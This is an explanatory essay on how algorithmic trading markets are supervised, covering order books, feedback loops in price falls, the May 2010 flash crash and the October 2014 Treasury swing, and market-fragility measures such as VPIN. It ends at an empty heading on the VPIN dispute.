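# Human oversight of automated trading and the monitoring of market-wide behaviour

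## How automated markets work and who supervises them

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures, currencies and other financial instruments by computer programs that decide at least part of each order: whether to send it, when, at what price, in what size. Exchanges began to pass orders along electronically in the 1970s, and investment funds, banks and specialist trading firms have since moved most of their dealing from people on telephones to software. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays. (ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors.)

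People remain responsible for what the programs do. Someone at the trading firm, the exchange or a public authority has to notice when trading goes wrong and stop it, even though orders arrive far faster than anyone can read them. What can go wrong and who can notice it depend on how an exchange matches orders.

### The order book

A typical electronic exchange keeps an order book for each instrument, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell it, ranked by price. These offers are limit orders. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. The highest waiting offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest waiting offer to sell is the ask. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at once with the waiting offers. According to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015), a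 market order is sure to trade but never at a better price than the current bid or ask, while a limit order may get a better price but may not trade at all.

In this invented example, an investor sends a market order to sell 1,200 shares into the bids below. The last two columns show the same order book a moment after several buyers have cancelled their bids.

| Price offered | Shares wanted | Shares sold | Shares wanted after cancellations | Shares sold |
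|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100.00 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.99 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.98 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.95 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 99.80 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 800 |

In the full book, the sale uses up three price levels and part of a fourth. The investor receives 99.98 on average, and the best remaining bid is 99.95, five cents lower than before. Traders say such an order "walks the book", a phrase that *Non-average price impact in order-driven markets* (2021) uses only for market orders larger than the volume waiting at the best price. In the thinned book, the same order pushes the best bid down to 99.80, a fall four times as large.

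The difference between the two cases is liquidity, meaning how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Limit orders generally add liquidity and market orders use it up. Cancellations, which involve no trade, also remove it, as *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) points out. When few orders remain and the gaps between their prices are wide, even a small order can move the price sharply. *Liquidity Crisis, Granularity of the Order Book and Price Fluctuations* (2009) uses this contrast between a thick and a sparse book to explain large price jumps. The damage an order does therefore depends on the state of the book when it arrives, so a supervisor can't tell a harmless sale from a disruptive one by inspecting the order alone.

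### What each kind of algorithm reacts to

An execution algorithm carries out a trading decision that someone else has already made. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, for example, the algorithm splits that "parent" order into small "child" orders and sets their timing, price and size. Some algorithms sell evenly through the day, while others track market volume and sell faster when trading is busy. According to the official account, selling by a volume-tracking algorithm set off the US flash crash of 2010. A flash crash is a very fast, deep price move that largely reverses within minutes or hours.

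Market makers continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. Their algorithms react mainly to the shares they have accumulated and to other traders' orders. A market maker that has bought more than it wants lowers its prices to attract buyers and put off sellers. If trading turns one-sided or the price becomes hard to judge, it can move its buying and selling prices further apart or cancel its offers, which is one way the full book in the table can become the thin one.

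Arbitrage algorithms react to gaps between prices that should move together, such as those of a Nikkei 225 future and the shares in the index. They buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one. This normally keeps prices consistent, but it also spreads a fall from one market to another within moments.

Directional algorithms bet that a price will rise or fall, based on a signal such as the recent trend, a news item, a statistical pattern or the output of a machine-learning model. Two programs with similar signals will tend to trade the same way at the same time, even if their owners don't know of each other.

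Japan is one of the few places with official figures on the mix of strategies high-speed trading firms use, because it requires those firms to register. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025), directional strategies made up around 45% of the value that high-speed firms traded in Tokyo shares from January to June 2025, market making and arbitrage around 15% each, and a residual "other" category about 25%. In futures and options on the Osaka Exchange, the split was roughly 30% directional, 20% market making, 10% arbitrage and 40% "other". The size of the "other" category makes the breakdown imprecise, but the figures are evidence against the idea that high-speed firms are mostly market makers.

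### How much of the trading is automatic

High-speed traders' share of the market depends heavily on whether one counts orders or value traded. In Tokyo shares, they sent about 75% of new orders and about 85% of cancellations in the first half of 2025, according to the FSA, but accounted for only about a third of the value traded. In Osaka, they sent around 99% of new orders and accounted for 35% to 50% of the value. Part of the gap comes from the types of orders they use. About 85% of high-speed orders in Osaka were "fill and kill" orders, which trade whatever they can at once and drop the rest, and the exchange counts the ones that expire this way as cancellations. Fifty-five registered firms did all of this high-speed trading.

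These figures understate the algorithmic share because they leave out slower programs, such as a pension fund's execution algorithm. Indian figures cover more algorithmic trading. Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump in share* reports that algorithms produce over half of share-trading volume on the National Stock Exchange, India's largest, and about 40% on its rival BSE, with the share up fourfold in a decade. Mampatta (2026) reported from the National Stock Exchange's data that the share of turnover through dealer-operated terminals there fell from more than 60% in the financial year 2015 to about 25.1% in 2026.

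In a survey by the consultancy Crisil Coalition Greenwich, European institutional investors said they execute only about 35% of their volume through algorithmic strategies. This does not necessarily contradict ESMA, because the figure covers only the volume for which the investor's own desk picks an algorithm. A broker who receives the rest may well use one too, so there is probably no single correct percentage.

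The Japanese data also give limited evidence of how high-speed firms behave under stress. In April 2025, orders and trades in Tokyo rose sharply, and these firms' share of both did not change. They therefore did not leave the market for the month, but monthly totals can't show whether they left for as little as ten minutes, which is long enough for a crash.

### Who can see what, and who can stop it

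The trading firm has the closest view of its own trading. It knows its orders, its positions on every exchange and, at least in principle, what its programs are supposed to do. EU rules require both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader to monitor live trading. ESMA specifies that the head of the same trading desk does not count as independent. The firm can also intervene most precisely. It can block a single order before it reaches the market, withdraw an algorithm from one instrument or market, or use a kill switch, which cancels outstanding orders and stops new ones. It cannot see other firms' positions or intentions, so it may not know that many others are selling for the same reason.

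An exchange sees every order its members place on its own book, in sequence, but not the orders they place elsewhere. It can reject orders at the gateway, disconnect a member, or halt trading under a circuit breaker, a rule that applies when a price moves more than a set amount. In Australia, the main exchange, ASX, handled 81.5% of share turnover in the last quarter of 2025 and its competitor Cboe handled the other 18.5%, according to *Equity market data for quarter ending December 2025* from the securities regulator, ASIC. Each exchange therefore sees only part of the market, but ASIC's surveillance system captures all orders and trades in the country's listed shares.

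A public authority may see more of the market than any firm or exchange, but it doesn't see the reasons behind the orders. ESMA notes that when a firm runs several algorithms at once, supervisors struggle to link disorderly trading to the strategy responsible, partly because firms disagree about what a strategy is. Some count trading across many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands. The authority ordinarily works through licences, inspections, reviews across many firms and penalties, all of which are slow. It can usually order a suspension of trading, but only the firm and the exchange are likely to act within the first seconds of a malfunction.

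Banks complicate this division of labour because many specialist trading firms rely on them to guarantee that trades will settle. If a client's program malfunctions and the client cannot pay, the bank carries the loss. Jackson (2026) described what the bank can do to intervene in *Frenemies at the gates*, a speech on behalf of the Bank of England's supervisory arm. If the client's orders pass through the bank's own systems, the bank can block them instantly. If the client connects to the exchange directly, the bank learns of trades only after they have happened, and must telephone the client or use whatever remote shut-off controls the trading venues provide.

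A bank can ask each exchange to cap what a client may trade, but Jackson considered these caps far from perfect. Some count gross value, so a client that buys 10 million of a share and sells 10 million has used 20 million of its limit while holding nothing. Banks also tend to set caps that add up to more risk than they want, so that clients have room to move between venues. A client may then stay within its cap at every venue while its overall position goes well past what the bank intended.

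### Machine time, staff time, committee time

According to Jackson, trades now execute in microseconds or even nanoseconds. A bank that gathers reports of a client's trades from several venues needs seconds to add them up, and tens of seconds in busy periods. An alert then goes to a person, so human action comes minutes after the trade, and a single minute is 60 million microseconds. The delay can be hours in markets where the bank receives trade reports only at the end of the day.

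Jackson's figures describe a bank watching a client from outside, which is close to the worst case. A firm's own automatic checks run inside its order systems and don't require a telephone call. Jackson also thought the gap might stop growing, because signals between trading centres already travel at nearly the speed of light, while the banks' systems can still get faster.

Committees make rules far more slowly than automated markets move. After a flash crash hit Nordic share markets in 2022, ESMA and the national authorities jointly reviewed firms' controls in 2024, and the resulting guidance is dated 26 February 2026. Rules made at this pace can't respond to an event as it happens, so they can only set out in advance what machines and staff must do.

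Share markets receive too many orders for people to read one by one. ASIC's *Equity market data for quarter ending June 2026* reports 8.7 orders for each trade in Australian shares, and Australia is a mid-sized market. Combined with the values and average trade sizes in the same release, that implies about 30 million orders a day, or some 1,400 a second over a six-hour session. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each order would get through 2,160 in a session. The market would need about 14,000 reviewers, and trading would be delayed while they checked the orders.

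The method would not work even with unlimited staff, because faults can often be seen only in the total. An execution algorithm stuck in a loop can send thousands of child orders that are each small and sensible but together far exceed the parent order. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total as well as the individual orders. The thinned book in the table above is a similar case, since no single cancellation was remarkable.

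Oversight of automated trading is now split between machines and people. Before an order reaches a market, automatic pre-trade controls check it against limits that people have set. People monitor aggregates, such as a client's total position, the number of messages per second, clusters of warnings from one algorithm, and the liquidity left in the order book. Their decisions can affect more than a single order. Under EU rules, for example, an alert from live monitoring can lead a firm to withdraw a whole algorithm or leave a market.

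### In the loop, on the loop, and what the law counts

Engineers distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches an automatic system and can intervene. Trading often combines the two. A trader may be in the loop when approving the parent order to sell a million shares, then on the loop while the algorithm sends several thousand child orders that nobody approves.

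The EU's main securities law, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". A firm whose traders approve every order therefore has some basis for arguing that its human intervention is not limited and that its orders fall outside the definition, though approval alone may not be enough to exclude them.

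ESMA rejected the argument in its 2026 briefing, reasoning that a trader's authorisation does not change the fact that a computer algorithm set the price, quantity or timing. Setting one such parameter is enough to meet the definition. The law exempts systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process them after the trade, and ESMA takes this exemption to cover only cases in which a person determines every trading parameter. A simple router is therefore exempt, but a "smart" router that also adjusts the size of the order is not.

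The briefing is not binding, and a court might give more weight to the words about human intervention, but ESMA's reading seems to describe the risk correctly. A trader who approves an order has a few seconds to judge it, mostly from the computer's own numbers, and the order enters the same order book as a fully automated one. Under this reading, a firm that adds an approval button must still meet the requirements for testing, pre-trade controls and live monitoring. Those requirements do not apply if the algorithm only points out an opportunity, a person then decides on the order, and no algorithm executes it.

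## How trading algorithms amplify a price fall

When the order book is thin, a sale can push the price down by filling buy orders at successively lower prices. This leads to a crash only if the fall prompts more selling or drives buyers away, so that the next sale lowers the price further. When a price move triggers trades that push the price further in the same direction, the cycle is called a feedback loop, and it can occur even when every program involved is working as its owner intended.

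### Where the extra selling comes from

An execution algorithm that tracks market volume sells a fixed share of recent trading volume. If the share is 9% and 10,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next one. The rule is based on the assumption that high volume means many willing buyers. But in a falling market, volume can rise because short-term traders are reselling contracts to each other within seconds. Each resale counts as volume, so the algorithm sells faster even though no investor has yet agreed to keep the contracts it has sold.

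This loop grows stronger the more often each contract changes hands. If a contract the algorithm sells goes through five trades before someone keeps it, those trades lead the algorithm to sell another 0.45 of a contract. At about eleven trades per contract, it sells one more for every one it has sold, and the selling sustains itself until the parent order runs out.

Market makers can add to a fall by protecting themselves. Suppose a firm is willing to lose $1 million in a bad minute, and each contract might lose $100. The firm can hold 10,000 contracts. If the market becomes more volatile and each contract might lose $500, it can hold only 2,000, so a firm that already owns 5,000 has to sell just when others want it to buy. Its bids disappear, the next sale moves the price further, and its risk estimate rises again. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) draws on a model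 by the economists Huang and Wang in which market makers choose to carry too little capacity to absorb a rare flood of sales, because being present all the time is expensive. They buy more only after the price has dropped far enough to pay them for the risk.

Other sales follow from rules that leave the owner no choice at the time. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price reaches a set level. When the price falls to 95, every stop-loss order set at 95 becomes a sale, usually at whatever price is available. If those sales push the price down to 94, they trigger the orders set at 94.

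Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, has a similar effect. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money, and has promised its lender never to hold shares worth more than five times its own money. It starts exactly at that limit. If the shares fall 3%, the fund's own money shrinks to $17 million and the limit drops to $85 million. It now holds $97 million of shares, so it must sell $12 million of them. If each $1 million of selling lowers the price by 0.1%, the sale causes a further fall of 1.2%, which forces the fund to sell about $4 million more.

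When share-index futures fall first, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell the underlying shares. This supports futures prices and lowers share prices, so at first arbitrage spreads the fall across both markets without adding to it. The fall starts to reinforce itself when lower share prices trigger stop-loss orders and cause market makers in shares to withdraw, and traders who watch the shares then sell futures. Arbitrage can also fail if arbitrageurs stop trusting the prices in one market or can't trade there, and the futures market then loses an important group of buyers.

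### A simple multiplier

The fund's first forced sale turned a fall of 3% into a further fall of 1.2%, which is 0.4 of the original. Call this fraction g and the initial shock s. If g stays the same, the shock s causes a fall of gs, which causes a fall of g²s, and so on:

s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s/(1 − g), as long as g is below 1.

| g | Final fall from a 3% shock | Fall after the shock and three more rounds |
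|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 0.6 | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 8.9% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 10.3% |

When g is high, it affects the final fall far more than the size of the shock does. If the initial fall is 3%, raising g from 0.4 to 0.5 adds one percentage point to the final fall, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. The g values of loops that act on the same price add together. Two loops with a g of 0.4 would each turn a 3% fall into 5% on their own, but together they have a g of 0.8 and turn it into 15%. A firm could therefore measure its own loop correctly, judge it to be mild, and still contribute to a severe crash.

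The last column shows roughly how much of the fall an interruption can prevent. When g is 0.4, the fall is nearly over after three more rounds, but when g is 0.9, about two thirds of it is still to come.

The formula assumes that g is constant, that the falls are small enough to add together, that the initial shock is the only news, and that nobody buys because the price has become attractive. In practice g changes as the price falls. The leveraged fund holds fewer shares after each sale, so its later sales are smaller and the total fall is about 4.8% rather than 5%. In a thinning order book g rises, because each sale moves the price further than the last. It can exceed 1 for a while, and the formula then gives no finite answer, although a real price eventually stops falling.

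A real cascade ends when the forced sellers have finished, when new buyers arrive, or when an exchange halts trading. Forced sellers finish when a parent order is complete, the stop-loss orders are used up, or the fund is back under its limit. Buyers who think the price is too low may take much longer to arrive, because they have to notice the fall, make sure it isn't a response to news, and find the money. A flash crash largely reverses once they buy, but the multiplier describes only the fall and not this recovery.

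### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case began on 6 May 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly reconstructed it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September 2010. All times here are Eastern.

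Markets were already nervous. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, mentioned Greece's finances, the British election and a coming US jobs report in her testimony to the Senate. According to the joint report, the bids waiting in the E-mini order book had shrunk from almost $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30. (One group of researchers later claimed that VPIN, an indicator of one-sided trading, had given a warning hours before.)

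At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used an execution algorithm that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and, as the regulators put it, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the company had taken more than five hours.

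For about the first nine minutes, high-frequency traders, other short-term traders and some longer-term investors absorbed the selling. Arbitrageurs also bought futures, while selling shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the same index. Between 2:41 and 2:44, however, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to get rid of what they had accumulated, and the E-mini fell about 3%. As trading volume rose, the execution algorithm sold faster.

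The fall had spread to shares by then. According to Schapiro, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 3.9% on the day at 2:42 and lost another 573 points, or 5.49%, over the next five minutes.

In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined net holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The volume loop was close to full strength, since almost all of this trading passed contracts between traders who did not keep them.

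By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, testified that sales of 1,100 contracts by several traders had then pushed the price down 12.75 index points, or 51 of its minimum steps of 0.25 points, in about half a second. Kirilenko and colleagues put the average quantity waiting at the best price that week at roughly 500 contracts, so on an ordinary day a sale of 1,100 might have moved the price by two or three steps.

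The drop triggered a safeguard called Stop Logic, which pauses trading when stop-loss orders are about to push the price beyond a set range (six points for the E-mini). For five seconds, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then held an auction to set an opening price, as it does every morning, and resumed trading at 2:45:33. The E-mini steadied and began to rise.

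Five seconds is too short for people to assess a market, so the new bids presumably came mostly from programs. The pause probably helped by stopping fast traders from exchanging contracts with each other and letting bids build up before further selling could use them up. This is an inference from a single case, and buyers might have been about to return anyway.

### The second collapse, in single shares

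Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. According to the joint report, trading firms had set their share-trading programs to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data and excessive losses. Some firms soon resumed, others offered worse prices, and a number withdrew completely. This was good practice for any one firm, because a person on the loop intervened when the program met unfamiliar conditions. But many firms intervened at once, and together they removed the bids that investors' sell orders needed.

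Sell orders kept coming, many of them from small investors' stop-loss instructions. In some shares they used up every serious bid and reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent that market makers posted only to meet a duty to quote. CME Group recorded a low of $39.37 for Procter & Gamble at 2:47:15, down from above $60 earlier in the day. It recorded a price of one cent for the consultancy Accenture at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had reopened. The New York Stock Exchange had switched both shares to a slower mode of trading at around 2:46, but other exchanges had not, and brokers' systems sent orders to those exchanges, whose order books may have been emptier. CME had an interest in placing the worst of the trouble outside its own market, but its time stamps support that account.

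Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. They did not cancel a sale at 59% below the 2:40 price. The cancellations also hurt some buyers. If a trader bought at a tenth of the normal price and quickly resold at half of it, the exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the sale, so the trader owed shares he no longer had. Firms that feared this had a reason not to trade while prices were at their lowest. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop, and most shares had recovered too. Regulators later introduced trading pauses for single shares.

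### What the account records reveal

Kirilenko and colleagues, several of whom had worked at the CFTC, obtained the exchange's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, including the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days, end those days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and stay close to its end-of-day position throughout the day. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, "Market Makers". They sorted these accounts by their conduct before the crash, so an account stayed in its group even if it behaved differently during the crash.

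High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and Market Makers never more than 1,500, on 6 May or on the days before. The mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000. While prices were falling, large investors' sales exceeded their purchases by 33,944 contracts. The two groups of intermediaries could not have held this difference even briefly without holding far more than they had at any time that week. Most of it went to accounts classed as Opportunistic Traders, many of which were probably buying futures and selling shares. If so, arbitrage absorbed most of the selling pressure in the futures and passed it on to the share market.

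High-frequency traders' share of trading went down from 34.2% to 28.6%, but total volume more than doubled, so they must have traded at least two thirds more contracts than usual. These figures don't support the popular account that they simply withdrew from the market. The researchers also tested whether traders had changed their behaviour. For each second, they related the change in a group's holdings to the price change in that second and in the previous twenty, and compared the results for the fall on 6 May with those for ordinary trading. They found a significant change for Market Makers during the fall, but no significant change overall for High Frequency Traders.

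High Frequency Traders can worsen a price fall even when they trade as they usually do. On ordinary days, they accounted for about 34% of the selling that hit waiting bids at the best price. Their share was 55% in the last 100 contracts before the best bid gave way, and 15% in the first 100 at the new, lower price. They were quick to take the last bids before a price drop, then left most of the selling to others. They did much the same on 6 May. When the order book is full, this costs slower traders a fraction of a price step, but when it is almost empty, it removes bids that nobody is going to replace.

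In a May 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the abstract of the final version, they report only that these traders' trading pattern didn't change, which is a safer claim. The researchers could see trades but not orders that never traded, so they could not directly observe bids being withdrawn. They also stated that their comparison of holdings and prices does not establish cause.

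Many supervisory alerts flag a firm when it departs from its usual conduct. Such alerts would probably have missed the most active traders in the market on 6 May, because those traders were behaving as they usually did in unusual market conditions.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report put the mutual fund company's sale at the start of the chain of events. CME Group (2010) objected within a day that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May, and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling them. CME considered the sale a genuine hedge by an investor with a $75 billion portfolio, in a market that had good reasons to fall.

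CME's percentages are correct, but total volume is the wrong basis for comparison because it counts a contract again each time one fast trader passes it to another. The sale required buyers who would keep the contracts, and it was more than twelve times the most that all the intermediaries together held at any point in those four days. By the time of the pause, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, slightly more than the difference between what large sellers sold and large buyers bought during the fall. Without this seller, the two amounts might have come close to balancing, although some of those buyers presumably appeared only because the price had dropped.

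Nanex, a market data company, raised a different objection. It argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately and so could not have been pushing the price down. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade immediately. Nanex was therefore wrong about half of the orders, but its point weakens the account of an algorithm forcing the price down by trading through the order book.

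A stronger reason for doubt is that the algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts after the pause, while prices were rising quickly. The same seller was therefore following the same rule during both the crash and the rebound. The sale can explain where the selling pressure came from and why it hit the futures first, but not why the market collapsed at 2:45 and recovered a moment later, or why Accenture traded at one cent.

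In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Arbitrageurs normally connect the two markets, so a seller of futures also benefits from buyers in the share market. If that connection fails, the seller has only the buyers on the futures exchange, and in the crash their capacity was small. This explanation fits the sudden change at 2:45 better than the steady sale does. It is also compatible with the account records, as long as arbitrageurs stopped late, after absorbing most of the selling.

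Fragmentation also helps explain the falls in single shares. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Madhavan, who found that trading in the exchange-traded funds that fell to stub quotes was relatively scattered across venues. But US share trading was just as fragmented on 5 May, when there was no crash, so fragmentation can make a market fragile but doesn't explain why it broke on a particular afternoon.

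In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the complaints, Sarao's program kept offers to sell $170 million to $200 million of E-minis slightly above the market price on 6 May, and changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times to keep them from being filled. At times they made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell in the order book. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

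His orders could have made the crash worse. Programs that used the order book to gauge supply would have greatly overestimated it, and may have lowered or withdrawn their bids. The authorities alleged only that he contributed to the imbalance. A larger role is unlikely because, by their own account, he switched his program off at about 2:40, five minutes before the steepest part of the fall. They also accused him of using the technique on many other days, none of which ended in a crash. His false offers were also in futures, so they do little to explain what happened to individual shares once the futures had begun to recover.

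These explanations are more compatible than the debate about them suggests. In terms of the multiplier, the mutual fund company's sale caused most of the shock, and pacing that sale to trading volume added some of the amplification. Withdrawn bids and broken links between markets raised g. Sarao may have slightly increased both the shock and g. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". That seems right about the depth of the crash, but it gives too little weight to the large sale as the trigger, for which the evidence is much stronger than for any other.

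### A crash without a trigger

On 15 October 2014, a similar event took place in the market for US government bonds, or Treasuries, but investigators found no counterpart to the mutual fund company. Prices surged suddenly and then dropped. The market was worth $12.7 trillion at the time, according to *Just Released* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, and was one of the most heavily traded in the world. Feedback loops can also amplify a rise in prices, for example when traders who have bet on lower prices must buy to limit their losses.

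At 8:30 that day, the government published retail sales figures that were modestly worse than forecasters expected, and yields fell. *Joint Staff Report*, a set of slides by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues on the official inquiry, describes an abrupt move and reversal in prices within twelve minutes, starting at 9:33, "despite the apparent absence of news". The yield on the ten-year bond dropped by about 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in roughly six minutes and then climbed back about as fast. Over the whole day it moved within a range of 37 basis points, as the law firm Proskauer noted in its summary, but closed only 6 basis points below where it had opened.

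Five bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board and both regulators that had investigated the 2010 crash, produced the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). According to the U.S. Treasury, they used non-public data from the markets for both the bonds and the related futures. Even with this data, their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement", as quoted by Proskauer. The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists the conditions they identified: changes in investors' positions and in their feelings about global risk, a decline in the depth of the order book, and changes in the flow of orders and the supply of liquidity.

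The staff may have missed a trigger, and Liberty Street Economics called their report preliminary. Given the multiplier, it is also possible that there was no large trigger to find. Nobody knows what g was that morning. If it was 0.9, an initial move of 1.6 basis points would have been enough to produce a swing of 16. The market had just traded on disappointing retail sales, so such a small initial move would not have stood out.

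## Measuring market fragility from orders and trades

A supervisor who knew g, the ratio of a further price fall to the fall that caused it, could recognise a fragile market before anything went wrong. But g depends on stop-loss levels, loan terms and risk limits that firms keep private, so nobody can compute it while a market is open. Orders, cancellations and trades can be observed immediately, and researchers have proposed several indicators based on them as substitutes for g.

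### Spread, depth, price impact and order imbalance

The spread is the gap between the bid and the ask. Market makers widen it when they are nervous, which makes it a natural warning sign, but it describes only the best price on each side. If the lowest offer to sell in the invented order book from the first section is at 100.02, the spread is two cents both before and after the cancellations, even though the same sale of 1,200 shares pushes the bid down four times as far in the thinned book. The effective spread, which *How Much Screening Buys a Second* (2026) uses to measure market makers' losses on outdated prices, captures this difference because it compares the price a trader actually got with the midpoint between bid and ask. For this sale, that gap grows from about 3 cents a share to about 15. But the effective spread can be measured only after a trade, and a seller who can see that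 the book is thin may wait.

Depth is the quantity of orders waiting at or near the best prices. It was informative on 6 May 2010, when the bids in the E-mini order book shrank by more than half before the crash. But depth includes orders that traders can cancel in a fraction of a second, and some that they never meant to fill, like Sarao's that day. Depth can also make a market look weaker than it is, because market makers who show small quantities may replace them after every trade.

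Price impact is the price change that goes with a given amount of net buying or selling. Kyle derived it in a 1985 model in which one informed trader hides among uninformed ones. It is now universally known as Kyle's lambda, according to *ForesightFlow* (2026). If net sales of 1,000 contracts lower the price by half a point, lambda is 0.0005 points per contract.

This straight-line rule works badly for large orders. In tests of *M3* (2026), a model that generates artificial streams of orders, researchers fed evenly sliced orders of different sizes into simulated five-minute markets. The price moved roughly with the square root of the order's size, as an older rule of thumb predicts:

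price move = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Y is a constant, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Suppose Y is 1, a normal day's volume is 2 million contracts and normal daily volatility is 1.5%. For the 75,000 contracts the mutual fund company set out to sell in 2010, the rule gives a fall of about 0.3%. The E-mini fell ten times as much in the four minutes from 2:41. The rule still holds as an average over thousands of orders in markets that mostly had enough buyers.

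Order imbalance is the difference between the volume that buyers initiate and the volume that sellers initiate, where the initiator is whoever accepted the other side's waiting offer. A large imbalance may mean that many people want to sell, or that one pension fund's execution algorithm is halfway through a large order it has split into smaller ones. *How Much Screening Buys a Second* treats its own measure of one-sided trading as an upper bound because a split order looks one-sided over a short period even if the investor behind it has no special information. Imbalance can also understate fragility. If fast traders pass contracts back and forth and initiate about as many purchases as sales, volume rises and the imbalance shrinks as a share of it, even as the remaining buyers are running out.

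A supervisor can watch all four, or have a machine-learning model combine them into a stress index. VPIN is an attempt to get a usable warning from the last one alone.

### How VPIN works

Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. If good news is coming, informed traders buy from the market maker at the old price, leaving the market maker short just before the price rises. Traders call such order flow toxic.

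The theory behind VPIN starts with the probability that an order comes from an informed trader, or PIN. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, describe a model in which there is news in a trading period with probability α. Informed traders' orders then arrive at rate μ, all on the same side. Uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers each arrive at rate ε, whether there is news or not. The share of orders from informed traders is

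PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε).

With α = 0.4, μ = 50 and ε = 40, PIN is 20/100, or 0.2. If good and bad news are equally likely and would make the asset worth 101 or 99, a market maker needs an opening spread of 0.2 × 2, or 40 cents, to break even.

Nobody can observe α, μ or ε directly, and estimating them is difficult in a market with hundreds of thousands of trades a day. Easley and colleagues therefore took a shortcut. Uninformed buying and selling roughly cancel out, so the typical imbalance should be close to αμ, while total volume corresponds to αμ + 2ε. They divide trading into "buckets" of equal volume V and compute, over the latest n buckets,

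VPIN = sum of |buy volume − sell volume| / (n × V).

In this invented example, each bucket holds 1,000 contracts.

| Bucket | Bought | Sold | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 480 | 40 |
| 2 | 450 | 550 | 100 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 300 | 700 | 400 |
| 5 | 120 | 880 | 760 |

The differences add up to 1,500, so VPIN is 1,500/5,000, or 0.30. If the next bucket contains 100 bought and 900 sold, its difference of 800 replaces the 40 from bucket 1, and VPIN rises to 0.45. VPIN is the same whether an imbalance comes from buying or selling. Bucket 3 raises it even though more was bought than sold, and a market that swings between heavy buying and heavy selling can score as high as one with heavy selling throughout.

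Easley and colleagues set a bucket at one fiftieth of average daily volume and calculated each reading from 50 buckets, so a reading covers about a day of normal trading. They measure time in volume because important news tends to bring a burst of trading. On 6 May 2010, their method produced 137 readings instead of the usual 50.

The formula also depends on which trades were purchases. The usual "tick rule" counts a trade as a purchase if the price has just risen and as a sale if it has just fallen. Easley and colleagues thought this unreliable in a fast market, and introduced "bulk classification", which divides each minute's volume between purchases and sales according to how far the price moved. If the price didn't change, half of the volume counts as bought. If it rose by one standard deviation, 84% does, and if it fell by two, about 2% does. Any large price move within a minute therefore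 produces a large calculated imbalance, whoever initiated the trades.

### The dispute over VPIN

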